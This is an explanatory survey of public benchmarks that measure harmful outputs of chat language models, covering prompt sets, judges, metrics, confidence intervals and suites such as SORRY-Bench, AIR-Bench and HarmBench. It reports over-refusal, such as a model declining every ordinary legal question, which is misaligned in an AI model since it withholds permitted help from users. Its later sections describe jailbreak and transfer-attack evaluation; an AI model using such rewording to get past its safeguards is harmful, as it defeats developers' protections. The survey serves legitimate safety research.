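# Public benchmarks for harmful outputs of chat language models, including harmful code

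## How a harmfulness benchmark works

Chat language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write replies to users' messages. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, fraud or malware, and many add filters that block such requests or the replies to them. A harmfulness benchmark tests how well these measures work, using a fixed set of prompts and a fixed way of scoring the replies for harm. This lets different people run the same test on different models. Universities and AI companies have published dozens of these benchmarks, some for ordinary text and some for computer code.

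A benchmark result depends on the prompt set (the list of requests), the model as tested, the judge that labels each reply, and the metric that turns the labels into a number. To illustrate all four, suppose a benchmark includes the mild request "How do I get into a locked car without the key?"

### The prompt set

Someone who has locked their keys in the car might ask how to open it without them, and so might a thief. The benchmark's author has to decide which of them to assume. A full answer counts against the model if the question is on a list of harmful requests, under theft, while a refusal counts against it if the question is on a list of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The author can remove the ambiguity by adding that the car belongs to a stranger, but few real thieves would phrase the request that way.

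Most prompt sets come with a harm taxonomy, a list of categories for sorting the prompts. The categories often follow company rules more closely than any general idea of harm. HarmEval, for example, has 550 prompts in 11 categories, which include malware and fraud but also tailored financial advice. Its creators generated the prompts by machine from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, according to *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety* (Röttger, 2025). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 tied their definitions or measures to an established framework, not counting regulation or societal standards. It also found that 143 rely on isolated single exchanges. In such a test, the model gets the car question with no earlier conversation to show who is asking.

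### The model as tested

A model's name does not fully identify the system that a benchmark tests. An operator can place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the conversation, and one written for a locksmith's help desk could easily lead the model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse. Filters are separate programs that screen the request or the reply, and a company may run them in its consumer app but not for programmers who call the model directly. In that case, tests through the two routes examine slightly different systems.

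Sampling settings also affect the results. A language model picks each word from a set of weighted candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The same model can therefore refuse the car question in one run and answer it in the next. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the mean flip rate, which tracks how often the model's decision changes between runs, was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. A single sample per prompt put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class, while ten or more gave 98% reliability. These results support repeating runs even at temperature 0, where one might expect the model to behave identically every time.

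Yu and colleagues want evaluators to record, word for word, the access point and date, inference settings, random seeds, system prompt, judge version and scoring instructions. Actual records are less complete. AIR 2024, a benchmark that takes its harm categories from government regulations and company policies, names its judge but does not fully record whether testers used an app or a programming interface, or with what settings. The software adds further variation. Of 31 safety benchmarks examined in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), only 39% had code that ran without modification, so two teams may patch the same benchmark differently before they get a score.

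### The judge

Suppose a model is asked how to break into a car. It replies that it cannot help with that, but adds that a driver who is locked out can call a locksmith or roadside assistance. A judge that searches for stock phrases of apology will label this a refusal, though a human reader might call it a helpful answer. If the reply instead opens with a warning about theft and then gives working instructions, the phrase-matching judge may still record a refusal, while a judge that assesses the content will record a harmful reply. The model might also give a long, confident answer that would not open any car. Whether that counts as harmful depends on whether the benchmark instructs the judge to assess the model's willingness to help or the usefulness of its answer.

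The judge may be a person, a classifier (a smaller program trained to sort text) or another language model with written instructions. People are slow and expensive, so large benchmarks mostly rely on software. In AIR 2024, the language model GPT-4o assigns 1 to a refusal, 0.5 to an ambiguous reply and 0 to harmful compliance. AIR 2024 reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 between these labels and human ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high agreement, but judges still make errors, and every error affects the score.

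### The metric

Three rates cover most of what benchmarks publish:

- refusal rate = requests the model declined ÷ requests sent
- harmful-response rate = harmful requests that got a harmful reply ÷ harmful requests sent
- over-refusal rate = harmless requests the model declined ÷ harmless requests sent

When the prompts are adversarial, meaning reworded or wrapped to get past the model's refusals, the harmful-response rate is called the attack success rate.

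The refusal rate and the harmful-response rate do not have to add up to 100%. If a model declines 85 of 100 harmful requests, answers 8 harmfully, and gives vague, off-topic or harmless replies to the other 7, its refusal rate is 85% and its harmful-response rate is 8%. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would give 15%, almost twice the true harmful-response rate. AIR 2024 publishes a refusal rate that counts only replies with a score of 1, so subtracting it from 100% would count ambiguous replies as harmful.

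The over-refusal rate identifies models that score well on safety by refusing too much. A model that declines every request has a harmful-response rate of zero and a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests, but it is useless, and its over-refusal rate is 100%.

Benchmarks can use the same metric name for different calculations. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and the definitions behind their scores. It found that some versions of attack success rate count every success, others merge successes that use the same strategy, and others grade severity. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Solanke acknowledges that there is still no programmatic count of the conflicting labels, but the examples are reason enough to read a benchmark's definition before its score.

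All three rates also treat every prompt as equal. A harmful reply about a locked car weighs as much as a harmful reply about explosives. Yu and colleagues found only 36 benchmarks of 210 that distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Nor do the rates reflect how often people make each kind of request. The same authors propose a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real conversations in that category

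The paper applies the correction to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from AIR 2024 and shares from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The model declined 97.8% of self-harm requests, which make up about 0.05% of conversations, so the non-refusal rate multiplied by the share is about 1 in 100,000. For sexual content, the refusal rate is 84.8% and the share is 5.93%, which gives about 9 in 1,000. (The paper prints 1.2 in 1,000 for that row, and its figure for violence does not follow from its formula either; the self-harm and hate rows are correct.) The refusal rates differ by 13 percentage points, but the products differ by a factor of roughly 800. The correction has the flaw described above, since it counts every reply that is not a refusal as exposure to harm, but it does show that a refusal rate alone is a poor guide to what users will encounter.

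### How much a score of 8% tells you

Eight harmful replies to 100 prompts is a harmful-response rate of 8%. If the 100 prompts are a sample of all the requests the author could have written, another sample would have given a somewhat different count. A confidence interval expresses how different. The Wilson interval, a standard one for proportions, takes the observed rate p, the number of prompts n, and a constant z that is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

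centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.08 and n = 100, the centre is 0.0955 and the half-width is 0.0544, so the interval runs from 4.1% to 15.0%. The centre lies above 8% because the formula pulls estimates from small samples towards one half. This is sensible because the true rate can be further above an estimate near zero than below it. The effect is clearest for a model with no harmful replies in 100 prompts. The simpler textbook formula, p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives that model an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved it safe, while Wilson's formula gives 0% to 3.7%.

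A second model with 14 harmful replies to 100 prompts would have an interval of 8.5% to 22.1%. This overlaps the first model's interval, so a ranking of the two would be unreliable. Ten times as many prompts would narrow the intervals considerably. For example, 80 harmful replies to 1,000 prompts would give an interval of 6.5% to 9.8%.

Even this interval is a lower limit on the uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but 100 prompts made from ten requests, each worded ten ways, carry much less information than 100 separate ones. It also leaves out the judge's mistakes and the run-to-run variation from sampling. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 166 of 210 benchmarks (79%) use pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only metric, typically without even a basic interval.

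### Three things that people call "code safety"

Harmful code complicates each of the four parts, partly because the phrase covers three different tests. For example, a user can ask the model to explain in words how criminals steal passwords, or ask for a program that steals them, which is a request for malicious code. A user can also ask for an ordinary login page for a bakery's website, and the model can write one that stores customers' passwords without protection. That page is insecure code because it contains a weakness that an attacker could exploit, even though nobody intended harm.

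A judge can assess the explanation by reading it. Reading may not be enough for the malicious program, since code that looks dangerous may not run, so a benchmark can run the code in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The request for the bakery's login page is harmless and declining it would be over-refusal, so the refusal rate is not a meaningful measure of safety there. The useful figure is the share of ordinary requests for which the model writes a program with an exploitable weakness. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others, so a claim that a model is "safe for code" means little unless the reader knows which test it is based on.

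### How many benchmarks there are

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a systematic review, gives the most careful count of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models. Searches combining the obvious keywords return thousands of results and still miss relevant work, so Röttger and colleagues started with 44 datasets they already knew. They published the list online, received 51 more from other researchers, and found another 49 by following citations. The resulting 144 datasets were published between June 2018 and December 2024, with nine from 2020 or earlier and 102 from 2023 and 2024.

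Not all 144 are harmfulness benchmarks. The reviewers define safety broadly and sort the datasets by purpose:

| Purpose | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Broad safety (several kinds of harm) | 53 |
| Bias against social groups | 33 |
| Narrow safety (one kind of harm) | 25 |
| Value alignment (ethical and social views) | 23 |
| Other (moderation data, competition prompts) | 10 |

Most of the harmfulness benchmarks are among the 78 broad and narrow safety datasets, which also include tests for things such as flattery and respect for privacy.

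The review largely leaves out code. Röttger and colleagues exclude datasets aimed at code-generation models, along with images and audio, and leave them for future work. One of their two examples of an excluded dataset is CyberSecEval, which Bhatt and colleagues published in 2023 as a secure-coding benchmark. But the review also describes how Bhatt and colleagues used a language model to expand a small expert-written set of cyberattack instructions into 1,000 prompts, and the online catalogue lists those prompts under narrow safety. The review therefore covers requests for help with an attack but not tests of whether a model writes secure programs, so its total of 144 cannot be used as a count of code benchmarks.

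About half of the datasets (70) are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 26 come from templates, which are sentences with slots that a program fills with different words. Of the 102 datasets from 2023 and 2024, 21 consist entirely of text from language models, most often a version of GPT-3.5. In 2024, 34 of 59 new datasets reused entries from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before. The reviewers see this as a sign of a maturing field, but it has two drawbacks they do not dwell on. Good scores on two benchmarks that share prompts are not independent evidence, and older prompts have had more time to end up in training data.

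Developers used very few of these datasets when they released models. The reviewers read what developers had published about the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular public leaderboard in July 2024. Developers reported some quantitative safety result for 16 releases, and a result on at least one open dataset for 13. For 11 of the 16, they relied at least partly on undisclosed in-house data. They used only 14 open datasets across all 29 releases, six of them only once. The two most used were TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ, which measures social bias; neither includes harmful requests.

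Röttger and colleagues conclude that the field has plenty of datasets but uses them inconsistently, and that developers should move towards shared, open tests, with common standards for dataset quality and common procedures for running them. They identify two large gaps in the datasets. First, 113 of the 144 are in English only. Second, few draw on what people actually type to chat models. Adversarial prompts, which are attracting growing interest, show how models respond to determined attackers but not to vulnerable users who mean no harm.

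Later counts are larger, but they can't be read as a single trend because each uses its own inclusion criteria. Röttger's catalogue contained 149 datasets by April 2025. In 2026, Yu and colleagues counted 210 benchmarks and Solanke counted 195, of which 165 are in English only. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, for models that use tools or run code. Röttger and colleagues found more new datasets in 2024 than in 2023 and expected another record in 2025, whereas Solanke found that publication peaked in 2023, fell 18% in 2024 and dropped further in 2025. Some of that fall may be because recent work takes time to enter a catalogue.

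Almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but reporting on benchmarks for responsible AI "remains sparse", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The news site AI News noted that, in the report's table, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the benchmarks tracked, and GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, a harmfulness benchmark.

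Official guidance on how to run such tests is also new. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmarks for public comment. NIST wrote in the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published a best-practice document that excludes refusal testing from its scope.

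## Lists of harmful requests

The simplest harmfulness benchmarks are lists of requests that a model should decline, worded bluntly with no attempt to hide their purpose. The tester sends each request in a new conversation and counts the replies that help. These benchmarks assume a model that answers messages. Older language models could only continue a piece of text, so the first safety tests gave them text to continue.

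### Tests from before chat assistants

RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) contains about 100,000 sentence openings taken from web text. The model finishes each sentence, and Perspective API, a Google classifier for abusive comments, scores the result for toxicity. Testers usually treat anything above 0.5 as toxic. ToxiGen (2022) uses machine-written statements about minority groups in the same kind of test.

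This method suits chat models poorly. A chat model given half a sentence may ask what the user wants done with it, so the test doesn't show how the model would answer a request. The classifier is the bigger problem. It detects insults and slurs, but a clear, courteous guide to laundering money contains neither. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tried Perspective on chat replies that people had already labelled, and it caught 1.4% of those that helped with a harmful request. Most authors have since dropped the format. Of the 144 datasets in the review by Röttger and colleagues, nine use autocomplete-style text and 88 use open-ended questions or instructions.

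In 2022, Anthropic had crowdworkers try to draw harmful replies out of its models in conversation, an exercise called red teaming, and released the transcripts. These are closer to real use than most later sets because the crowdworkers were reacting to a live model. They aren't strictly a benchmark, since they come with no fixed way of scoring a new model's replies, but later researchers have taken prompts from them. SALAD-Bench, a 2024 suite of 21,000 prompts, draws on them and on seven other public sets.

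### AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and SimpleSafetyTests

Zou and colleagues published AdvBench in 2023 together with an automated method for attacking chat models. They wrote some requests by hand and generated more with Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, an open model without the usual refusals, giving it five examples at a time. In *UnifiedBench*, a 2026 workshop paper, Sá, Senna and colleagues count 520 "harmful behaviours" in the set, plus 574 harmful strings that a tester tries to make a model repeat word for word. AdvBench has no harm taxonomy. Any compliant reply to a harmful behaviour counts as a success for the attacker, and the original judge searched replies for stock refusal phrases. The AdvBench paper's main results measure the attack, so they reveal little about how models handle the requests without an attack.

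All of AdvBench's requests are commands, so its scores slightly overstate how often models comply with harmful requests phrased as questions. When Xie and colleagues rewrote their own commands as questions, six of eight models complied less often, by 1 to 13 percentage points, and the other two complied 2 points more often.

Do-Not-Answer (2023), by Wang and colleagues, is more systematic. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and the researchers edited and filtered them down to 939. The prompts cover five broad areas, divided into 12 types of harm and 61 specific risks, with about 15 prompts per risk. The areas are information hazards, malicious uses, discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and harms from people's interaction with chatbots. They match five of the six areas in an earlier taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues, and the sixth is harms from automation.

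SimpleSafetyTests (2023), by Vidgen and colleagues, has 100 handwritten prompts in five areas: illegal items, physical harm, scams and fraud, child abuse, and a group for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. It is meant to expose critical failures, and a short list is enough for that because even one reply that helps with child abuse is alarming. It is much weaker as proof of safety, since a model that gives no harmful replies to the 100 prompts could still have a true rate of harmful replies of up to 3.7%.

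Handwritten prompts aren't obviously better than generated ones. Röttger and colleagues compare SimpleSafetyTests with HarmfulQ, 200 questions generated by a version of GPT-3.5, and find them similar. The suites differ more seriously in which harms they include and in what proportions.

### Building SORRY-Bench

SORRY-Bench began as an attempt to fix those proportions. Xie and colleagues collected ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench, Do-Not-Answer and SimpleSafetyTests, and found that their harm categories did not match. Some datasets had a single category for "illegal activities", while others separated tax fraud from illegal drug use. The single category is hard to apply because laws differ between countries. Hate speech can be a crime in Germany, but the First Amendment often protects it in the United States.

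The team merged the ten taxonomies and split the broad categories into narrower ones. GPT-4 then sorted the old prompts into this draft. Wherever it found no suitable category, four of the researchers read the prompt and decided whether to add a category or divide an existing one. They repeated the sorting and reading until all four agreed that the taxonomy needed no more changes. It ended up with 44 categories in four groups:

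- hate speech generation (5 categories)
- assistance with crimes or torts (19)
- potentially inappropriate topics, such as adult content, fake news and political persuasion (15)
- potentially unqualified advice, such as medical or legal advice (5)

The 3,656 sorted prompts were unevenly spread across categories. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and computer intrusion had many prompts, while self-harm had about a third as many as fraud. An average over such a collection mostly reflects how a model handles fraud and the other common categories.

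To balance the set, nine researchers took about five categories each and looked for ten good prompts per category. They could pick from the 3,656 prompts, edit them, or write new ones with the help of a search engine or an AI assistant. The guidelines required each prompt to be a specific, grammatical command with a clear unsafe purpose, and excluded requests that a model could answer safely. For instance, a question about why humanity should survive might draw either a hateful reply or a thoughtful one, so it is of little use for testing refusal.

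The result was 440 prompts, of which only 26 are identical to an older prompt. Because exact matches miss close paraphrases, the team also compared wording, dividing the number of words two prompts share by the number that appear in at least one of them. On this measure, 75 prompts (17%) scored above 80% against some older prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page, an entry in a database of benchmarks, lists 450 items rather than 440. The difference equals the number of prompts in one category, and two SORRY-Bench scores may not be comparable unless they come from the same version.

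The last step was rewriting. The team made 20 altered copies of each prompt, 8,800 in total:

- six writing styles, including questions, slang and misspellings
- five persuasion techniques
- four forms of encoding or encryption
- five languages other than English

GPT-4 rewrote the requests for style and persuasion, and Google Translate translated them into other languages. Several of these variants are adversarial prompts. Xie and colleagues see them as what an ordinary bad user might try, and leave more elaborate attacks to other benchmarks.

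### Fifty-six models on SORRY-Bench

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on human labels to judge the replies. A reply fails if it contains substantial content that helps with the request, even if it also includes an apology or warning. All other replies, including nonsense, count as refusals. The refusal rate and the harmful-response rate (called the "fulfillment rate" in the paper) therefore add up to 100%, unlike in many other suites.

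The team tested 56 models on the 440 plain prompts. The harmful-response rate was under 10% for the Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 models, between 20% and 50% for 27 models, and above 50% for eight, including several from the French company Mistral. The rate rose from 12% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 35% for its Llama 3 successor, but fell from 33% to 7% between versions of Gemini.

Some of these changes reflect what developers decided to allow. GPT-4o answered most requests for advice on adult content, which earlier GPT models had mostly refused. OpenAI's published rules of May 2024 allow such topics but prohibit erotica, and GPT-4o refused every request in the erotica category. Counting GPT-4o's answers on adult topics as failures therefore measures a disagreement about policy.

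The same difficulty is greater in the advice categories. One legal prompt is a request for help drafting a lease, and one medical prompt is a question about how to lower high blood pressure quickly. Nearly all the models answered the legal questions; the exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which refused every one. The medical, financial and legal categories together hold 30 of the 440 prompts. A model that answered all 30 and refused everything else would have a harmful-response rate of 6.8%, worse than Claude 2.1's 5.2%, though many users would prefer it. Xie and colleagues expect people to drop any categories they consider harmless, which is a good reason to publish results by category.

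A model's result in any one category is imprecise because it rests on ten prompts. Zero failures in ten gives a 95% interval from 0% to 28%. Averages across models are more reliable. Harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes had the lowest averages, at 9% to 11% over the 56 models. Only eight of the 44 categories averaged 50% or more.

### AIR-Bench 2024: categories from laws and company policies

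SORRY-Bench took its categories from other researchers, while *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) took its categories from governments and companies. People often call the latter benchmark AIR 2024, but that is strictly the name of its underlying taxonomy.

Researchers built the taxonomy from eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They extracted every risk that these texts mention and arranged the risks in four levels, which have 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from top to bottom. The top four categories are system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. A tester can score a model on only the categories that come from one law or one company's rules.

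For each of AIR-Bench's 314 categories, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus drafted requests, human experts edited them, and the models produced more from the edited versions, until each category had five to ten. Most prompts went through two or three rounds of manual editing. GPT-4o then rewrote each one in an uncommon dialect and again with an appeal to authority, and people checked the results. Zeng and colleagues intended these rewrites to be harder for models to refuse, so AIR-Bench contains more than plain requests. The final count of 5,694 prompts is consistent with 1,898 base requests, about six per category, in three versions each.

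Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models from ten organisations, using GPT-4o as the judge. Refusal rates ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct, an open model from Databricks, to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. They report that DBRX gave potentially harmful help nearly 85% of the time, a figure that counts ambiguous replies as harmful.

Models refused least in categories that older lists rarely include, such as automated decisions about people, political persuasion, and advice in regulated fields like medicine and law. In one prompt, the model plays a bank's assistant, receives an invented customer's credit score, income and debts, and must decide whether to approve a $50,000 loan. In cases like this, most models gave a decision without any caution about using it.

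Zeng and colleagues matched 23 of their 45 third-level categories to the EU's AI Act and concluded that no model's refusals fully fit its risk guidelines. Even the Claude 3 models refused only about 71% of requests in the 11 categories that the Act treats as high-risk or unacceptable. But the Act permits most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, if the people who build and operate the system meet duties such as human oversight, which a refusal rate doesn't measure. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark treats the model as the whole system and that complete refusal may not be ideal.

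Checking a company's models against its own policy is easier to justify. Anthropic's Claude 3 models refused over 90% of requests in most of the categories that Anthropic's policy covers, but under 20% in regulated advice. The average refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from above 60% in older versions to below 40% in the newest. Zeng and colleagues link the part of this fall that came from military requests to OpenAI's removal of that topic from its policy in January 2024. The link is weak, because one of the two versions with low refusal rates dates from November 2023, before the change.

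Zeng and colleagues also used the taxonomy to measure what three other suites leave out. Of the 45 third-level categories, SALAD-Bench covered 32, HEx-PHI (a 330-prompt set built around OpenAI's and Meta's rules) covered 23, and HarmBench (a suite for testing attacks) covered 12. None of the three had prompts on automated decisions, non-consensual nudity, or deterring people from voting or taking part in democracy in other ways. These figures are a fair measure of the gaps only if the AIR list is the right standard. Yu and colleagues credit the list with making clear whose values define harm, but point out that it does not account for risks that might emerge outside the institutions it draws on.

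| Suite | Year | Prompts | Harm categories | Who wrote the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 2020 | about 100,000 | toxicity only | web authors (sentence openings) |
| AdvBench (harmful behaviours) | 2023 | 520 | none | an open model, from handwritten examples |
| Do-Not-Answer | 2023 | 939 | 5 areas, 61 risks | GPT-4, with human editing and filtering |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 2023 | 100 | 5 | the researchers |
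| HEx-PHI | 2023 | 330 | 11 | earlier datasets, revised by models and experts |
| SALAD-Bench | 2024 | about 21,000 | 6 areas, 65 categories | eight earlier sets, plus a model tuned to comply |
| SORRY-Bench | 2024 | 440, plus 8,800 rewrites | 44 | earlier datasets and nine researchers |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 2024 | 5,694 | 45, divided into 314 | three language models, with human editing |

### Repeated prompts

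Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are near-duplicates that differ only slightly in wording, which is unsurprising given that one model wrote hundreds of them from a few examples. A tested model that reliably refuses requests on one common topic therefore gains several points for it, and the full list provides only as much information as a much shorter one.

Other suites also reuse these prompts. SALAD-Bench draws on both AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer. JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours for testing attacks, labels each entry with its source, and 45 come from AdvBench or the material behind HarmBench. Good results on AdvBench, SALAD-Bench and JailbreakBench therefore partly reflect the same prompts.

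SORRY-Bench avoids most of this by rewriting the prompts it borrows, but its taxonomy is still based on the ten older datasets. Categories were added only when an old prompt didn't fit, so a harm that none of those datasets contained had little chance of getting a category.

### Putting the lists on one scheme

If two suites have different categories, a tester can't tell whether a model that does badly on "fraud" in one would do badly on "economic harm" in the other. RedBench (2026) addresses this by merging 37 existing sets. UnifiedBench merges only three, and it shows in detail what such a scheme preserves and loses.

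Sá and colleagues combined all 520 harmful behaviours from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench, and the 80 from JailbreakBench that remained after they removed 20 duplicates. They added ten of their own, for a total of 810. Their common scheme has seven categories: physical harm, cybercrime, privacy, disinformation, toxicity, other illegal conduct, and "compliance". "Compliance" covers harmless requests whose answers would break an operator's instructions, such as asking a shop's chatbot for its views on politics. Where an original category had a clear equivalent in the new scheme, they moved all its prompts there. Two people sorted the rest by hand, including everything from AdvBench, and used "illegal" only when no narrower category fitted.

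The core categories of the three lists merged well, since cybercrime means much the same thing in each. The merged set no longer has JailbreakBench's categories for economic harm and government decisions. Sá and colleagues also put copyright and adult content into "illegal" with everything else, arguing that all of them test whether a model refuses on legal or normative grounds. The merged set therefore cannot be used to measure how a model handles copyright. It also contains AdvBench's repeated prompts, because they kept all 520 AdvBench prompts, which make up 64% of the total.

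Merging 37 sets requires more compromises, because each shared category has to fit every source. Merging also does not correct published scores. Scores from AdvBench's phrase-matching judge, for example, still contain that judge's errors after the prompts are relabelled. The merged set helps only when someone tests new models on it with one judge.

Sá and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, with ten prompts from each of seven categories. Human reviewers found seven unsafe replies out of 70 for each model, four of them in the compliance category. Outside that category, each model failed on three of 60 plain harmful requests. Sá and colleagues interpret these remaining failures as evidence that the two models have different weak spots, but each weak spot is based on only one or two unsafe replies. Even the 40% failure rate that both models had in the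 compliance category has a confidence interval from 17% to 69%.

### Mostly English

All the suites in the table are mainly in English, and SORRY-Bench is the only one of the five main chat suites whose published design includes translations. English also dominates the wider field. Of the 144 datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review, 113 are only in English, ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one dataset each. The remaining 16 combine English with other languages. One of these uses machine translation to cover 106 languages, while the other 143 datasets in the review together cover 31.

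Xie and colleagues sent eight models the SORRY-Bench prompts in Simplified Chinese, French, Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi. In Chinese and French, seven of the eight complied 2 to 15 percentage points more often than in English. Results in the three Indian languages, for which less training text exists, varied by model. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma complied 20 to 60 points more often than in English. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat complied 20 to 58 points less often, because they handled the languages poorly and their muddled replies counted as refusals. GPT-4o stayed within 4 points of its English rate throughout.

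A low harmful-response rate in Tamil can thus mean either that the model is careful or that it is incompetent, and a refusal benchmark alone cannot distinguish the two. Translation errors could also change a label, because Google Translate translated each prompt into the target language and each reply back into English before the judge saw it.

Some suites made for other languages have the same flaw, because a translated list carries English-speaking assumptions about what is harmful and misses threats that exist only locally. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers published between June 2021 and June 2025. It names eight that machine-translated existing tests and ten that wrote their prompts by hand. Others modified existing prompts, in some cases to fit local circumstances.

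The datasets in that review cover 111 languages, but very unevenly. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese and Tagalog appear in one each. About 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the best-resourced group, and 7.7% include one from the group with almost no digital text. Krasnodębska and colleagues also found that their sources use between one and 44 harm categories, with names and definitions that vary so much that the datasets are hard to merge. They propose another common taxonomy to address this.

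### What plain requests still measure

Lists of harmful requests reveal less and less about recent models in English. Stanford AIMS Lab marks SORRY-Bench as saturated, meaning that its scores no longer separate models well. In the lab's sample of 7,200 human-labelled replies, eight of 31 models behaved the same way on every item they received, so the items did not measure how much those eight differed.

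In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 frontier models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on prompts from AILuminate, a newer suite by the industry consortium MLCommons. In their original wording, the prompts drew unsafe replies 3.84% of the time, according to a majority vote of three language models. This is lower than the 20% to 50% that was typical on SORRY-Bench in 2024, but the figures aren't comparable because the prompts, harm categories, judges and models all differ.

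Low scores could mean that models recognise harmful purposes, or that they recognise the blunt phrasing these lists share. Galisai and colleagues suspect the second, because the rate of unsafe replies rose to about 55% when they reworded the same requests.

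## Benchmarks that test safeguards under attack

Models with nearly identical scores on plain requests can differ widely under attack. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 chat models on 200 plain requests. Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 70B, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1 complied with none of them. Under a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares adversarial prompts on some models and reuses them on others, the two Llama models complied 15% to 17% of the time and the two Claude models about 1%.

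An attack can also reverse a safety ranking. In November 2024, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues) scored nine models on HarmBench's requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 on the plain requests, ahead of GPT-4o mini (0.85) and Llama 3 8B (0.73). Under a transfer attack, it fell to 0.60 and ranked below both. The nine models' scores fell by 26% on average.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) supports Galisai and colleagues' suspicion that models learn to recognise blunt phrasing. The paper compares copies of one open model, Llama 2 7B, trained on different mixtures of safety examples. The copy whose safety examples were all plain requests complied with 1.9% of HarmBench's plain requests but 57.5% of adversarial prompts built from HarmBench requests.

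### What an adversarial benchmark fixes

Researchers who published attacks before 2024 mostly tested them in their own way. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers, with few attacks in common. Cutting off the model's reply at a different length changed the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge searched for stock phrases, so HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

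An adversarial benchmark standardises four things. The first is the set of behaviours, which are the specific harmful acts the attacker wants from the model. One behaviour can have hundreds of adversarial prompts, so fixing the behaviours lets researchers compare attacks on the same goals.

The attack budget covers the attacker's access and number of attempts. White-box attacks need the model's internal values, which outsiders have only for open models, while black-box attacks need only the ability to send messages. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) records the number of attempts but doesn't cap it. Against the open model Vicuna, one attack succeeded on 69% of behaviours with an average of 34 queries, and another reached 80% with 256,000. Success rates alone would make the second attack look better. The query counts leave out some of the work that attackers do in advance.

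Both teams also use a fixed judge and try to stop people from tuning their attacks to it. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier as their judge. They split their behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for the final test, and let attackers and defenders tune only on the first 100. Chao and colleagues bar anyone who submits an attack or defence from using the official judge to develop it.

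The last element is the reporting format. HarmBench defines the attack success rate for one behaviour as:

attack success rate = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behaviour, x₁ to x_N are the prompts the attack produces for it, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to prompt xᵢ, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The published figure averages this over all behaviours. A rate of 20% could mean that one prompt in five works for every behaviour, or that every prompt works for one behaviour in five. The first is worse for the defender, because an attacker who keeps trying can elicit any of the behaviours.

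JailbreakBench adds a public record of the prompts, model replies, judge's labels and settings for each attack, so that other researchers can check claimed results. Publishing working attacks is risky, but Chao and colleagues argue that most attack code was already public, that most of the information the attacks elicit can be found with a search engine, and that developers can train models on the prompts. They also gave the material to leading AI companies before releasing it.

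### Choosing the behaviours

Mazeika and colleagues used GPT-4 to summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote behaviours by hand with the summary as a guide. The 510 behaviours fall into seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. They also fall into four functional categories:

- standard (200): self-contained requests like those in AdvBench
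- contextual (100): requests that refer to an accompanying passage of text
- copyright (100): requests for protected text
- multimodal (110): requests that refer to an image

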